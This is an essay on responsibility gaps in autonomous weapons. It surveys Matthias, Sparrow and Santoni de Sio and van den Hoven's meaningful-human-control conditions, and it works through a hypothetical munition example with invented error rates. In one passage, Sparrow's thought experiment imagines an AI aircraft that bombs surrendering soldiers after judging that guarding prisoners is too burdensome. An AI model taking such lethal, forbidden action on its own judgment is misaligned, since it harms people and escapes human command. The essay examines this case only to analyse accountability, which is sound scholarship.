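# Responsibility gaps in autonomous weapons: when nobody both understands the system and answers for it

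## Autonomous weapons and what it takes to hold a person responsible

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People build it, set its limits and deploy it, but nobody approves the individual strikes. When it kills someone it should not have, it can seem that someone ought to answer for the death, although nobody meets the ordinary conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Early writers attributed the gap to machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a similar gap can arise with a weapon whose makers know its limits and whose users intend no misuse.

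### Which weapons count

Weapons that fit the definition predate the present interest in artificial intelligence. Radar-guided guns have defended warships against incoming missiles since the 1970s; the best known is the American Phalanx. The crew sets the target criteria and switches the system on. The gun then detects, tracks and fires at anything that meets the criteria, because a missile arrives too quickly for a person to approve each burst. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that stays over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harop can search a given area for objects that match set criteria and destroy them, while a person supervises and can intervene.

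Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, governments have argued for years over how to describe autonomous weapons. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), from the treaty's expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system can still fit this description if a human set the parameters of the target. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a meeting transcript (United Nations, 2026), and the report's description is nearly the same.

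Under this wording, a weapon doesn't have to learn or be sophisticated, so a gun that runs on fixed rules qualifies. The best-known argument about blame, discussed below, concerns a much narrower class of machines.

There are few reliable reports of autonomous weapons being used in 2025 and 2026. In September 2026, the Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* that countries already develop and use weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Countries have used defensive systems of this kind, such as Phalanx, for decades. The evidence for autonomous attacks on people consists largely of claims. In June 2026, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that ten drones with no human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Neither this claim nor a later allegation that a fully autonomous Russian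 weapon killed three people in Ukraine has been proven. In May 2026, several news organisations reported that humans still controlled the drones in that war.

### Knowledge and control

Before blaming someone for a harm, people ordinarily ask whether that person knew what they were doing and could have done otherwise. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) similarly requires that the agent know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives.

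Either condition, knowledge or control, can fail in ordinary life. A nurse who injects a patient from an ampoule that the factory filled with the wrong drug controls her actions but does not know what she is injecting, and we would not blame her. A driver whose steering locks a week after a proper service knows where the car is heading but cannot change its course. Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. If the ampoule was correctly labelled and the nurse never looked, she should have known what was in it, and she can be blamed partly for not knowing.

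Matthias argues that responsibility for a machine passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating manual. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do in normal use, which lets the operator predict and so control it, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. For simple objects, the manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because candle users have not been led to expect explosions. In some cases society accepts the loss and holds nobody responsible, as when a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of twenty minutes, and it falls into a hole.

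In this picture the maker hands over knowledge and responsibility in one package. The arrangement is fair only if the operator takes in both.

### Four things that can go missing

After a harm, people look for more than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that a gap can occur in each. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition against armoured vehicles and it destroys an ambulance.

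Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on intention, knowledge or control. A culpability gap exists if everyone connected with the strike has a legitimate excuse, as when the designers could not have foreseen the error, the officer had no reason to expect it, and the operator had no time to stop it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about the effect on both justice and incentives, because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

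Moral accountability is a milder form of responsibility, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others when they ask. A gap would arise if an officer could not explain to the ambulance driver's family, or even to himself, why the weapon attacked that vehicle. Causes include opaque software and commercial secrecy. A particularly important form of this gap, in the authors' view, arises during development, when engineers and others involved find it hard to discuss with one another what the technology is for.

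Officials owe public accountability to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question them and pass judgement. A gap arises when, for example, a defence minister must tell a parliamentary committee that a contractor owns the targeting software and will not disclose how it works.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. People can fail in this duty in two ways. They may not realise they have it, like an engineer who thinks only about technical performance, or they may realise it but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new AI-based weapon lawfully but use it unlawfully because their technical training was poor or because they could not resist pressure from superiors.

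These gaps can occur separately. A government can pay the ambulance driver's family in full and still have nobody who can explain the strike. But the gaps also make one another more likely, since a developer who never saw preventing wrongful strikes as part of the job is also unlikely to have warned anyone. They can arise without machine learning, too. Bureaucracies and large companies caused harms without clear culprits long before anyone trained a neural network, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

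### Machines that learn

Matthias focused more narrowly on machines that change their own rules while in use. A manual written at the factory cannot describe what such machines will do. He traced the programmer's loss of control through a series of techniques.

In a conventional program, the programmer writes each instruction and can inspect and correct it, so the errors are the programmer's own. A neural network stores information across a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only feed it test cases and watch the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, also removes the distinction between training and use. A group of lifts that adapts to traffic in an office tower has to keep experimenting, and some of its experiments will leave people stranded. The maker has to permit such errors because the machine cannot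 work without them. Some machines also act where their makers cannot see them, and Matthias includes the targeting systems of military missiles among these.

Responsibility requires knowledge and control, and for a growing class of machine actions neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough of either. Holding them responsible would therefore be unjust. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

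Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a "deflationist" reply, that such gaps are neither new nor alarming, and attribute its best version to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. On this view, bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is culpable. They should accept the same of a learning machine if it keeps risks as low as is feasible and distributes them fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci grant that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas the dispute about AI is over what counts as reasonable care. That objection seems right, but it also narrows Matthias's claim considerably, because the gap he describes would shrink as standards for testing and using such machines matured.

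### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war, where the stakes make it much harder to accept that nobody is responsible. His moral premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths, and that respect for an enemy demands at least this. He accepts that nobody may be to blame for an occasional accident, but he rules out any kind of weapon that typically makes it impossible to find someone responsible.

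Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack; perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame.

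The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have told the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the people who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. More importantly for Sparrow, a machine that learns from experience will come to make choices that its programmers could neither control nor predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

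That points to the commanding officer, and artillery offers a familiar model for blaming him. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and he answers for the decision to fire. Sparrow accepts this model for weapons that are merely unreliable. He thinks it no longer applies once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. Past some point, in his view, punishing the officer for what the machine did becomes unfair.

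The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold something responsible is to regard it as fit to be punished, and that punishment must make it suffer in a way others could recognise and even pity. He sees no prospect of a weapon that could suffer in this way. So either nobody answers for the deaths, or an officer is punished for acts he did not control, and Sparrow concludes that deploying the weapon is wrong either way. He compares this to using child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but don't understand enough to be blamed themselves.

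Much of the argument depends on what "chooses" means. Sparrow insists that by autonomy he means more than unpredictability, but he concedes that the precise sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. Critics who see a weapon as a tool, and its operation as a human decision carried out later, will always treat autonomous weapons like artillery. Sparrow himself treats existing weapons that way, and his argument is about machines that he expected to be built.

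### When the limits are known

Suppose a weapon does not learn after delivery, and its developers know from testing that it mistakes one sort of vehicle for another under certain conditions. Matthias's argument does not apply to this weapon, because its faults are already in the test results. Sparrow's main reason for excusing the programmers, that they could not predict or control the outcome, does not apply either.

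For both Matthias and Sparrow, there is no responsibility gap when the makers disclose a system's known limits and the user accepts them. Matthias discusses a lung cancer diagnosis system deliberately designed to err towards false alarms, and holds that nobody can justly blame the programmer for limitations that are clearly known beforehand. He adds that a seller of adaptive lifts might be at fault if the manual did not properly advertise the dangers. For Sparrow, whoever sends the weapon into battle is responsible for a limitation that its makers have disclosed.

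A general warning does not show that an officer has accepted the risk he is running. If he reads that a weapon "may misidentify vehicles" and supposes that this happens once in a thousand attacks, when the testers found it in one attack out of ten, he has accepted a much smaller risk. Matthias dismisses statistics in a footnote, saying that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum, this is no guarantee against errors and so no useful answer to the question of responsibility. The case of the artillery officer suggests otherwise. He cannot say where any one shell will fall, but he can know how widely shells scatter, and people judge his decision to fire on that knowledge. For a weapon with known limits, it therefore matters a great deal who has the figures and whether that person also expects to answer for the strike.

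### "Meaningful human control"

Policy debate approached the problem differently, through the slogan "meaningful human control". In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence wrote in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Ministers meanwhile assured parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group that works on the law of weapons, challenged this contradiction in *Killer Robots* (2013). The group pointed out that someone always sets some parameters for a mission, so "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which it said had three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons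 for proposing a target and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Later that year, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gave an example that is still cited. A person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, and has no other information, is part of the system but does not meaningfully control it. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining it and says that civil society groups and some states took it up. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its own directive on autonomy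 in weapons.

Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out what kind of control they required, and that "meaningful" was meant to start that discussion. The group proposed four elements to begin with: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement and a chance to intervene; and accountability for those who produce and maintain the weapon as well as for the commander. It also observed that all three kinds of information must at some point be brought together so that someone can make an informed judgement. It left open how much that person has to understand about the weapon, and the threshold for every other element.

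This openness worked diplomatically, since governments that disagreed about nearly everything else could endorse the phrase, but it was of little use to an engineer or a staff officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control, so they could not derive rules or design requirements from it. They noted that a person can be present, and can even make a real causal contribution to an attack, without being in a position to appreciate what the system can do. Naming a responsible officer by decree does not help either, because blame without the relevant control is unfair and courts may find it hard to enforce. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own theory includes a tracing condition, which requires at least one person in the design or use of the weapon who understands both what it can do and that others may hold them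 to account for it.

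## The argument that one person must both understand the weapon and expect to answer for it

The tracing condition comes from a theory of ordinary human action, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended to people who act through autonomous weapons.

### Guidance control

Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has causes that began outside the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a compatibilist theory because it does not make responsibility depend on a special power that only humans have. If responsibility did depend on such a power, handing any decision to a machine might immediately end human responsibility for it.

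They chose the theory that the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in a 1998 book. The book's chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (online edition, 2012) gives a first approximation, in which a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A "mechanism" is whatever process leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit.

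A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a good range of circumstances, it lets the person recognise strong reasons for or against an action and act on them. An agoraphobic lacks guidance control if he sees someone in the street who needs help and recognises that he ought to go out, but his phobia prevents him.

The mechanism is the person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do so, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and her evidence must support both beliefs. Someone acting under brainwashing or subliminal persuasion does not meet this requirement, even if the behaviour is intelligent and responsive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the coin is random and has to accept that others will hold her to account for the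 outcome. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon also leaves a decision to a device, but he may know far less about the weapon than she does about the coin.

### From the drunk driver to the pilot

A person can be responsible for something he did when he had no control. A drunk driver who causes an accident may be too drunk to respond to reasons, yet people blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice in this way "tracing". If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, tracing would place responsibility on that person instead.

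The drunk driver both made the earlier choice and caused the later accident, but with an autonomous weapon, many people make the earlier choices and a machine makes some of the later ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat the weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw support from philosophers who hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. A reader who finds that view far-fetched can still accept that officers carry out decisions through weapons.

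Van den Hoven had already worked on a similar problem in aviation. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that steer them away from other aircraft. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, but he can override it, and airlines have policies on when he should. Van den Hoven argues that before the pilot starts work, he has a duty to check whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or to have someone else check. If he could have checked but did not, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure.

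The duty applies before the flight because a user may be unable to question a system once he depends on it. According to the abstract of *How to be a responsible slave* (2009), van den Hoven argued that people who work with expert information systems are "epistemically enslaved" and so not morally responsible for the accidents they cause. The paper disputes his view.

No pilot can check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If they fail him through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers in particular have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. In such a chain, the person responsible is someone who failed in a duty. The weapons case is harder because each person in the chain may have only part of what responsibility requires.

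### The two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the two parts of guidance control into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires that a system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts in its environment. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. A weapon's sensors should report children at a target if and only if children are there. An image classifier that labelled animals as wolves or huskies failed to track the animals, even when its answers were correct, because it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. The reasons a weapon tracks may be those of designers, commanders or lawmakers, and they may be bad, so a weapon under meaningful human control can still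 cause wrongful harm.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The second is that others may have legitimate moral reactions to that same person because of those effects and the person's own role.

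Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend the tracing condition to ensure that people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify someone to blame. Someone who knows that a weapon makes mistakes in towns has little reason to intervene if he thinks its use is not his responsibility, and an officer who takes full responsibility doesn't know that he needs to intervene if he has never heard of the mistakes.

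### Why correct procedure is not enough

Armies already have elaborate procedures for deciding what to attack, and these might seem to satisfy the tracing condition. Roorda (2015) argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* that people remain in control of autonomous weapons if they follow steps like those in NATO's doctrine. In its six phases, staff analyse the commander's goals, develop and approve targets, compare the available weapons, assign them to targets, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results. They consider legal and operational requirements throughout.

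These phases lead to what Roorda calls the central decision, made at the last point where a person can still influence the violence. A sniper normally makes it when he pulls the trigger. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, the decision comes at launch, even though the platform fires only after it finds a tank.

The person who makes the central decision must be convinced that the effects will be lawful and consistent with orders. Roorda writes that to judge this, the person needs to know the situation, how the weapon is likely to perform, how the situation may change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the rules require. If in doubt, the person can limit the types of target, reduce the area or duration of the search, test the weapon again, choose another one, or cancel the attack. The weapon itself does not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians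 in every setting, as long as people use it only where its abilities are good enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept much of Roorda's argument. They agree that holding a recognised office helps to make someone a fair target for blame, and that a person can control an attack without being near it in space or time. Writers such as Peter Asaro disagree with the second point; Asaro thinks a human operator must initiate each attack shortly before it happens. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that Roorda seems to assume existing practices will be enough for any future weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. The list includes its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that battlespace, the risk of enemy tampering and the training of its operators.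 A procedure can require a commander to assess all this, but it cannot guarantee that he is able to. A legal duty also does not ensure that he sees the weapon's actions as his own.

Roorda partly anticipates the objection. He writes in a footnote that commanders and staff should be reasonably familiar with how a weapon would respond, and that this may be harder when it runs on millions of lines of code. He also notes the paradox that the more sophisticated a weapon is, the more a commander may restrict its use because he does not understand it. This answers the objection well when the commander knows he does not understand the weapon. But a commander who wrongly believes he understands it has no reason to restrict it, and he can go through all six phases conscientiously with the wrong idea of what it can do.

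Roorda's chapter leaves the question of whether anyone is legally responsible for a breach to criminal law and the law of state responsibility. This is more cautious than the claim Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven read him as making, that correct procedure leaves no accountability gap.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) raise a different objection to the wider view that commanders exercise control at the planning stage. They think this view is of little help with dynamic targeting, in which forces pursue targets that appear during an operation, and is deeply problematic where civilians are present. They object to the weapon's freedom after launch, so their objection would still apply if the commander knew everything the developers knew.

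### The programmer–commander case

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how tracing can fail by describing a weapon whose makers know its capabilities and limits well and whose military users do not intend to misuse it. The programmers are well aware of what it cannot do, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that the commanders will be able to make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders know that these decisions are their responsibility, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training or experience with it. Nobody both appreciates its limits and is aware that its behaviour will be attributed to them, so there is "arguably a responsibility gap".

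In the original case, the programmers and the commanders agree that the commanders are responsible for the weapon's use. It is easy to misremember this as a case in which each group thinks the other is responsible, so that nobody expects to answer for the weapon. An order naming a responsible officer might solve the problem in that version, but it would achieve nothing in the original, because the officer already accepts responsibility but does not understand the weapon.

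Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with the case of a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it in an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. They say that she satisfies the tracing condition, and that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. There is no responsibility gap, and she is clearly culpable. Control in this sense is separate from good conduct. The weapon is under control in the war criminal's hands, but not in the well-meaning officer's, because the war criminal knows what she is doing and can expect to answer for it.

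The argument assumes, without saying so, that nobody else in the chain both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. Testers, trainers, lawyers and procurement officials all work on a real weapon, and one of them might know its limits and also expect to share the blame. As the definition is worded, that person would satisfy the tracing condition, even if they were a junior tester with no say in the launch. This fits poorly with the aim of having people in place who can prevent harm, and it suggests that the definition should also require some power to act.

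### The logical form

Let U(x) mean that person x understands the weapon, and let A(x) mean that x has answerability for it. Meaningful human control requires that

∃x (U(x) ∧ A(x)),

which means that at least one person has both. In the programmer–commander case, the following is true instead:

∃x U(x) ∧ ∃y A(y) ∧ ¬∃z (U(z) ∧ A(z)).

Someone understands the weapon and someone answers for it, but no one person does both. Similarly, a company with one employee who speaks Finnish and another who can fly a plane may have no Finnish-speaking pilot. An inspector who asked whether anyone understood the weapon, and then whether anyone accepted responsibility for it, would hear "yes" both times and miss the problem. In the looser version, he would hear "no" to the second question because nobody answers for the weapon.

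There are sixteen combinations for one programmer and one commander. The table shows whether each one satisfies the tracing condition and, if not, what is missing.

| | Commander has both | Commander has understanding only | Commander has answerability only | Commander has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Programmer has both** | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| **Programmer has understanding only** | Satisfied | Nobody is answerable | Programmer–commander case | Nobody is answerable |
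| **Programmer has answerability only** | Satisfied | Reversed case | Nobody understands | Nobody understands |
| **Programmer has neither** | Satisfied | Nobody is answerable | Nobody understands | Nobody has either |

The condition fails in nine combinations. In seven of them, nobody understands the weapon or nobody expects to answer for it. The learning machines that worried Matthias and Sparrow come closest to the combinations in which nobody understands the weapon, and the looser version belongs with those in which nobody is answerable. In the remaining two, one person understands the weapon and a different person expects to answer for it. One of these is the 2018 case. In the other, the roles are reversed. A programmer might expect to take the blame for a weapon he has tested only in the laboratory, while a commander who has seen its mistakes in the field assumes the manufacturer will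 answer for them.

Tracing is a necessary condition for meaningful human control, so a weapon that fails it is outside that control. Concluding that there is also a responsibility gap requires the further premise that nobody can be responsible for what the weapon does without satisfying the tracing condition. Anyone who thinks the commander is to blame for not finding out more will reject that premise, even if they accept the rest of the argument.

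### The truck example

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how large the commander's mistake can be. A loitering munition flags vehicles as military and attacks them. Tests have shown that 97% of the vehicles it flags in open desert are military, but only 80% of those it flags in towns. The developers know both figures. The commander knows only the desert figure and assumes it holds everywhere. He accepts responsibility for the attack and sends munitions over a town, where they flag 50 vehicles.

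The commander assumes a 3% error rate, so he expects 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 mistaken attacks. The true rate is 20%, so he should expect 50 × 0.20 = 10. He is therefore using less than a sixth of the true figure when he weighs the harm to civilians against the military advantage. If the errors are independent, he would also put the chance of no mistakes at about 22% (0.97 to the power of 50), when it is really about one in 70,000.

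The munition's flags can be less reliable in the town even if it distinguishes military from civilian vehicles equally well in both places. Suppose it always flags 90% of the military vehicles it sees and 3% of the civilian ones. If 520 out of 1,000 vehicles in the desert are military, it will flag 468 military vehicles and about 14 civilian ones, so 97% of the flagged vehicles are military. If only 120 out of 1,000 vehicles in the town are military, it will flag 108 military vehicles and about 26 civilian ones, so only 80% of the flagged vehicles are military. The commander may have watched the munition perform very well in the desert, but he is wrong to apply the desert figure to the town.

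In the example, the developers understand the weapon and the commander expects to answer for it. If someone tells him the town figure and he launches the munitions anyway, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but one person now both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it, so the example becomes a version of the companion case. If he remains ignorant but the developers realise that people will hold them to account for those trucks, that also satisfies the tracing condition, although it helps nobody in the town unless the developers warn him.

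The example may also involve a failure of tracking, as a footnote by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggests. They imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank contains. A crew that knows about the error can still use the gauge, but a new crew unaware of it cannot. They conclude that the gauge tracks the fuel level only for the old crew. By the same reasoning, the munition's flags are useful to the developers, who know how much to discount them in a town, but misleading to the commander. Both failures occur because he does not have the second figure.

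### Being aware, or being able to be aware

The definition requires only that a person be "in the position to understand" that others may react to them. This suggests a capacity reading, on which it is enough that the person could have worked this out. In the example, however, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for someone who is actually aware that the machine's behaviour will be attributed to them, which requires an awareness reading.

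There is a responsibility gap on the awareness reading, because the programmers have not connected the weapon's behaviour with themselves and the commanders do not know its limits.

On the capacity reading, the gap may vanish. The programmers can probably work out that if a munition destroys ten civilian trucks, others will ask why they did not warn more clearly about towns. If so, they meet both halves of the tracing condition, even if they never thought about it. The commander may meet both as well. He already accepts responsibility, and if the town figure was in an annex he could have read, he could have understood the weapon's limits. The truck example would then satisfy the tracing condition through both the programmers and the commander, even though ten mistaken attacks would still be expected.

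The reason for the commander's ignorance therefore matters. Even in the example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that someone be in a position to appreciate the machine's limits. They attribute the commanders' overestimate to insufficient training or experience, which covers both an officer who skipped a course and one whose army never offered it. We can be sure the example shows a gap only if the army never offered the course.

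The word "legitimate" causes another difficulty. People can understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them only if those reactions would be legitimate. If the programmers disclosed the limits properly and handed over responsibility with the weapon, as Matthias's picture of the operating manual allows, blaming them might not be legitimate. They would then rightly lack answerability, even on the capacity reading. But to decide this, we must already know whether the programmers deserve blame, which the tracing condition was supposed to help settle.

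The awareness reading fits better with the origins and purpose of the theory. Fischer and Ravizza require that a person actually see that others may react to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people to be motivated to prevent harm, and a responsibility they could have noticed but did not will not motivate them. They also warn that a weapon may be outside control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own. But under the awareness reading, a programmer could avoid satisfying the condition by never thinking about the people his weapon might kill, which is hard to accept if ignorance can itself be culpable.

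The two readings seem to suit different purposes. To judge whether anyone is likely to stop a bad attack, we need to know what people actually understand and expect, and the programmer–commander case is convincing on this point. But whether anyone can fairly be blamed afterwards often depends on what they could have known. The case is much weaker here, because it does not show that the programmers and commanders were unable to know better.

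### Later versions of the conditions

Most of the early refinements concern tracking. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed in 2020 that the reasons behind an action can be arranged on a scale from near to distant. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, and her more distant reasons are to get home, sleep well and do her job properly the next day. To be under control, a system should respond to reasons along the whole scale. In the truck example, the commander's near aim is to destroy the vehicles that the munition flags, and a more distant aim is to win the battle without killing civilians. In the town, the munition serves the near aim at the expense of the distant one.

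Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that this scale is made up of intentions and plans, which can rest on mistakes. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Likewise, the commander is motivated by his belief that nearly all the flagged trucks are military, but the fact that one in five is civilian counts against the attack. Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, because theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's deny control to people who, like a drug addict, respond to their own cravings but cannot respond to good reasons.

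This creates a problem for identifying the responsible person by asking whose reasons a system tracks. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason to bring about the most happiness. If so, no normative reasons belong to the commander rather than the developers, and tracking cannot show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats the problem as real for any account that bases responsibility only on tracking.

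If Veluwenkamp is right, the exact wording of the tracing condition matters even more, and later papers word it differently. Veluwenkamp requires a person with the right mental and physical capacities for the role, who is "adequately aware" of that role and of the responsibility that comes with it. This is close to the awareness reading, and the programmer–commander case still fails the test. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* requires someone who understands the system and is "appropriately positioned" for moral responsibility, which seems to depend more on the person's role than on what they are thinking. Whether the programmers qualify would then depend on how an army and its contractors divide their duties.

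Other restatements drop the requirement that the person expect to answer for the weapon. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) restates the standard account as requiring that outcomes be traceable to a human who understood the system's capabilities. The programmers easily meet this requirement, so the case would no longer be a failure of control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which proposes that armed forces speak of command instead of control, defines control as a relationship in which an operator oversees a system and can intervene. Under this definition, the operator needs adequate awareness of the system but need not expect to answer for it.

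Some versions keep both ideas without clearly requiring them of one person. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, want humans to take part in a system's decisions in an "understandable, intervenable, and accountable manner". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, describes tracing as a link to the technical and moral understanding of "some relevant humans". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use nearly the same phrase when they introduce the condition, before their definition narrows it to at least one person. Read loosely, the plural would allow programmers to supply the technical understanding and commanders the moral understanding, which is the arrangement the definition was written to exclude. A checklist can also allow different people to satisfy different items. *A Practicable Operationalisation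 of Meaningful Human Control* lists awareness of the weapon and accountability as separate facets of control, so anyone who applies such a list would also have to ask whether the same person has both.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technologies for crisis management, changes the condition most. It requires a "responsible human or institution" to understand the system or be in a position to do so. An army might meet that requirement as an institution if its test centre has the town figure and its commander accepts responsibility, although neither the testers nor the commander alone would meet the original condition.

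## Why developers who know the limits may not feel answerable for the use

The programmers in the programmer–commander case leave responsibility for the weapon's use to the commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stipulate this attitude for the example, but interviews with people who build AI systems suggest that many real developers share it and that the way companies divide work encourages it.

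### How the division of work encourages the attitude

Since the 1970s, software engineers have sped up development and specialised by building large systems out of modules, self-contained parts whose inner workings other engineers can ignore. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, give the example of a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. Academics publish a method, open-source developers turn it into a trained model, and an integrator adapts the model to the plant's equipment. A vehicle classifier could reach a loitering munition in the same way. The person who trained it might know that it performs poorly in cluttered streets but never learn that it is part of a weapon.

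Developers who know they are building a weapon still work to someone else's requirements. Suppose that in the truck example the army's contract requires at least 95% of the vehicles flagged in open desert to be military, and does not mention towns. The developers deliver 97%. They have also measured 80% in towns, but they have met the contract. The army decides whether to send the munition over a town, and it may have good reasons to keep its plans secret. If it does, the developers know the error rate in towns but not whether the munition will be used there.

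Developers may also reasonably think that the commander is better placed to decide. He has intelligence about the town, legal advisers and the authority to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, and they have none of these. But he can only make that judgement properly if he has the town figure, and developers who regard the use as his responsibility have less reason to check that he does.

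### What developers say about responsibility

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 AI developers in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The interviews averaged 48 minutes and covered the developers' work and how ethics came into it. Orr and Davis deliberately left "ethics" undefined, then sorted the relevant passages into themes.

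Most of the interview responses fit a pattern in which laws, employers and clients set the aims, practitioners turn the aims into working systems, and users and the machines themselves then determine what happens. One private-sector interviewee said that their firm gives advice and will not break the law for a client, but that the decision is ultimately the client's. Another compared a technology provider to a gun-maker, who merely did his job if a soldier kills someone with the gun. A third said that accountability never comes up in discussions with clients, because clients do not know enough about algorithms to raise it.

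The interviewees did accept some responsibility for technical choices, which their clients could not supervise, and a few worried about effects they had failed to foresee. This matters for the tracing condition because a developer may expect blame for a bug in a classifier but not for attacks in which the classifier performed exactly as the tests predicted, such as the ten mistaken attacks in the truck example.

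Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI can cause harm, but they nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

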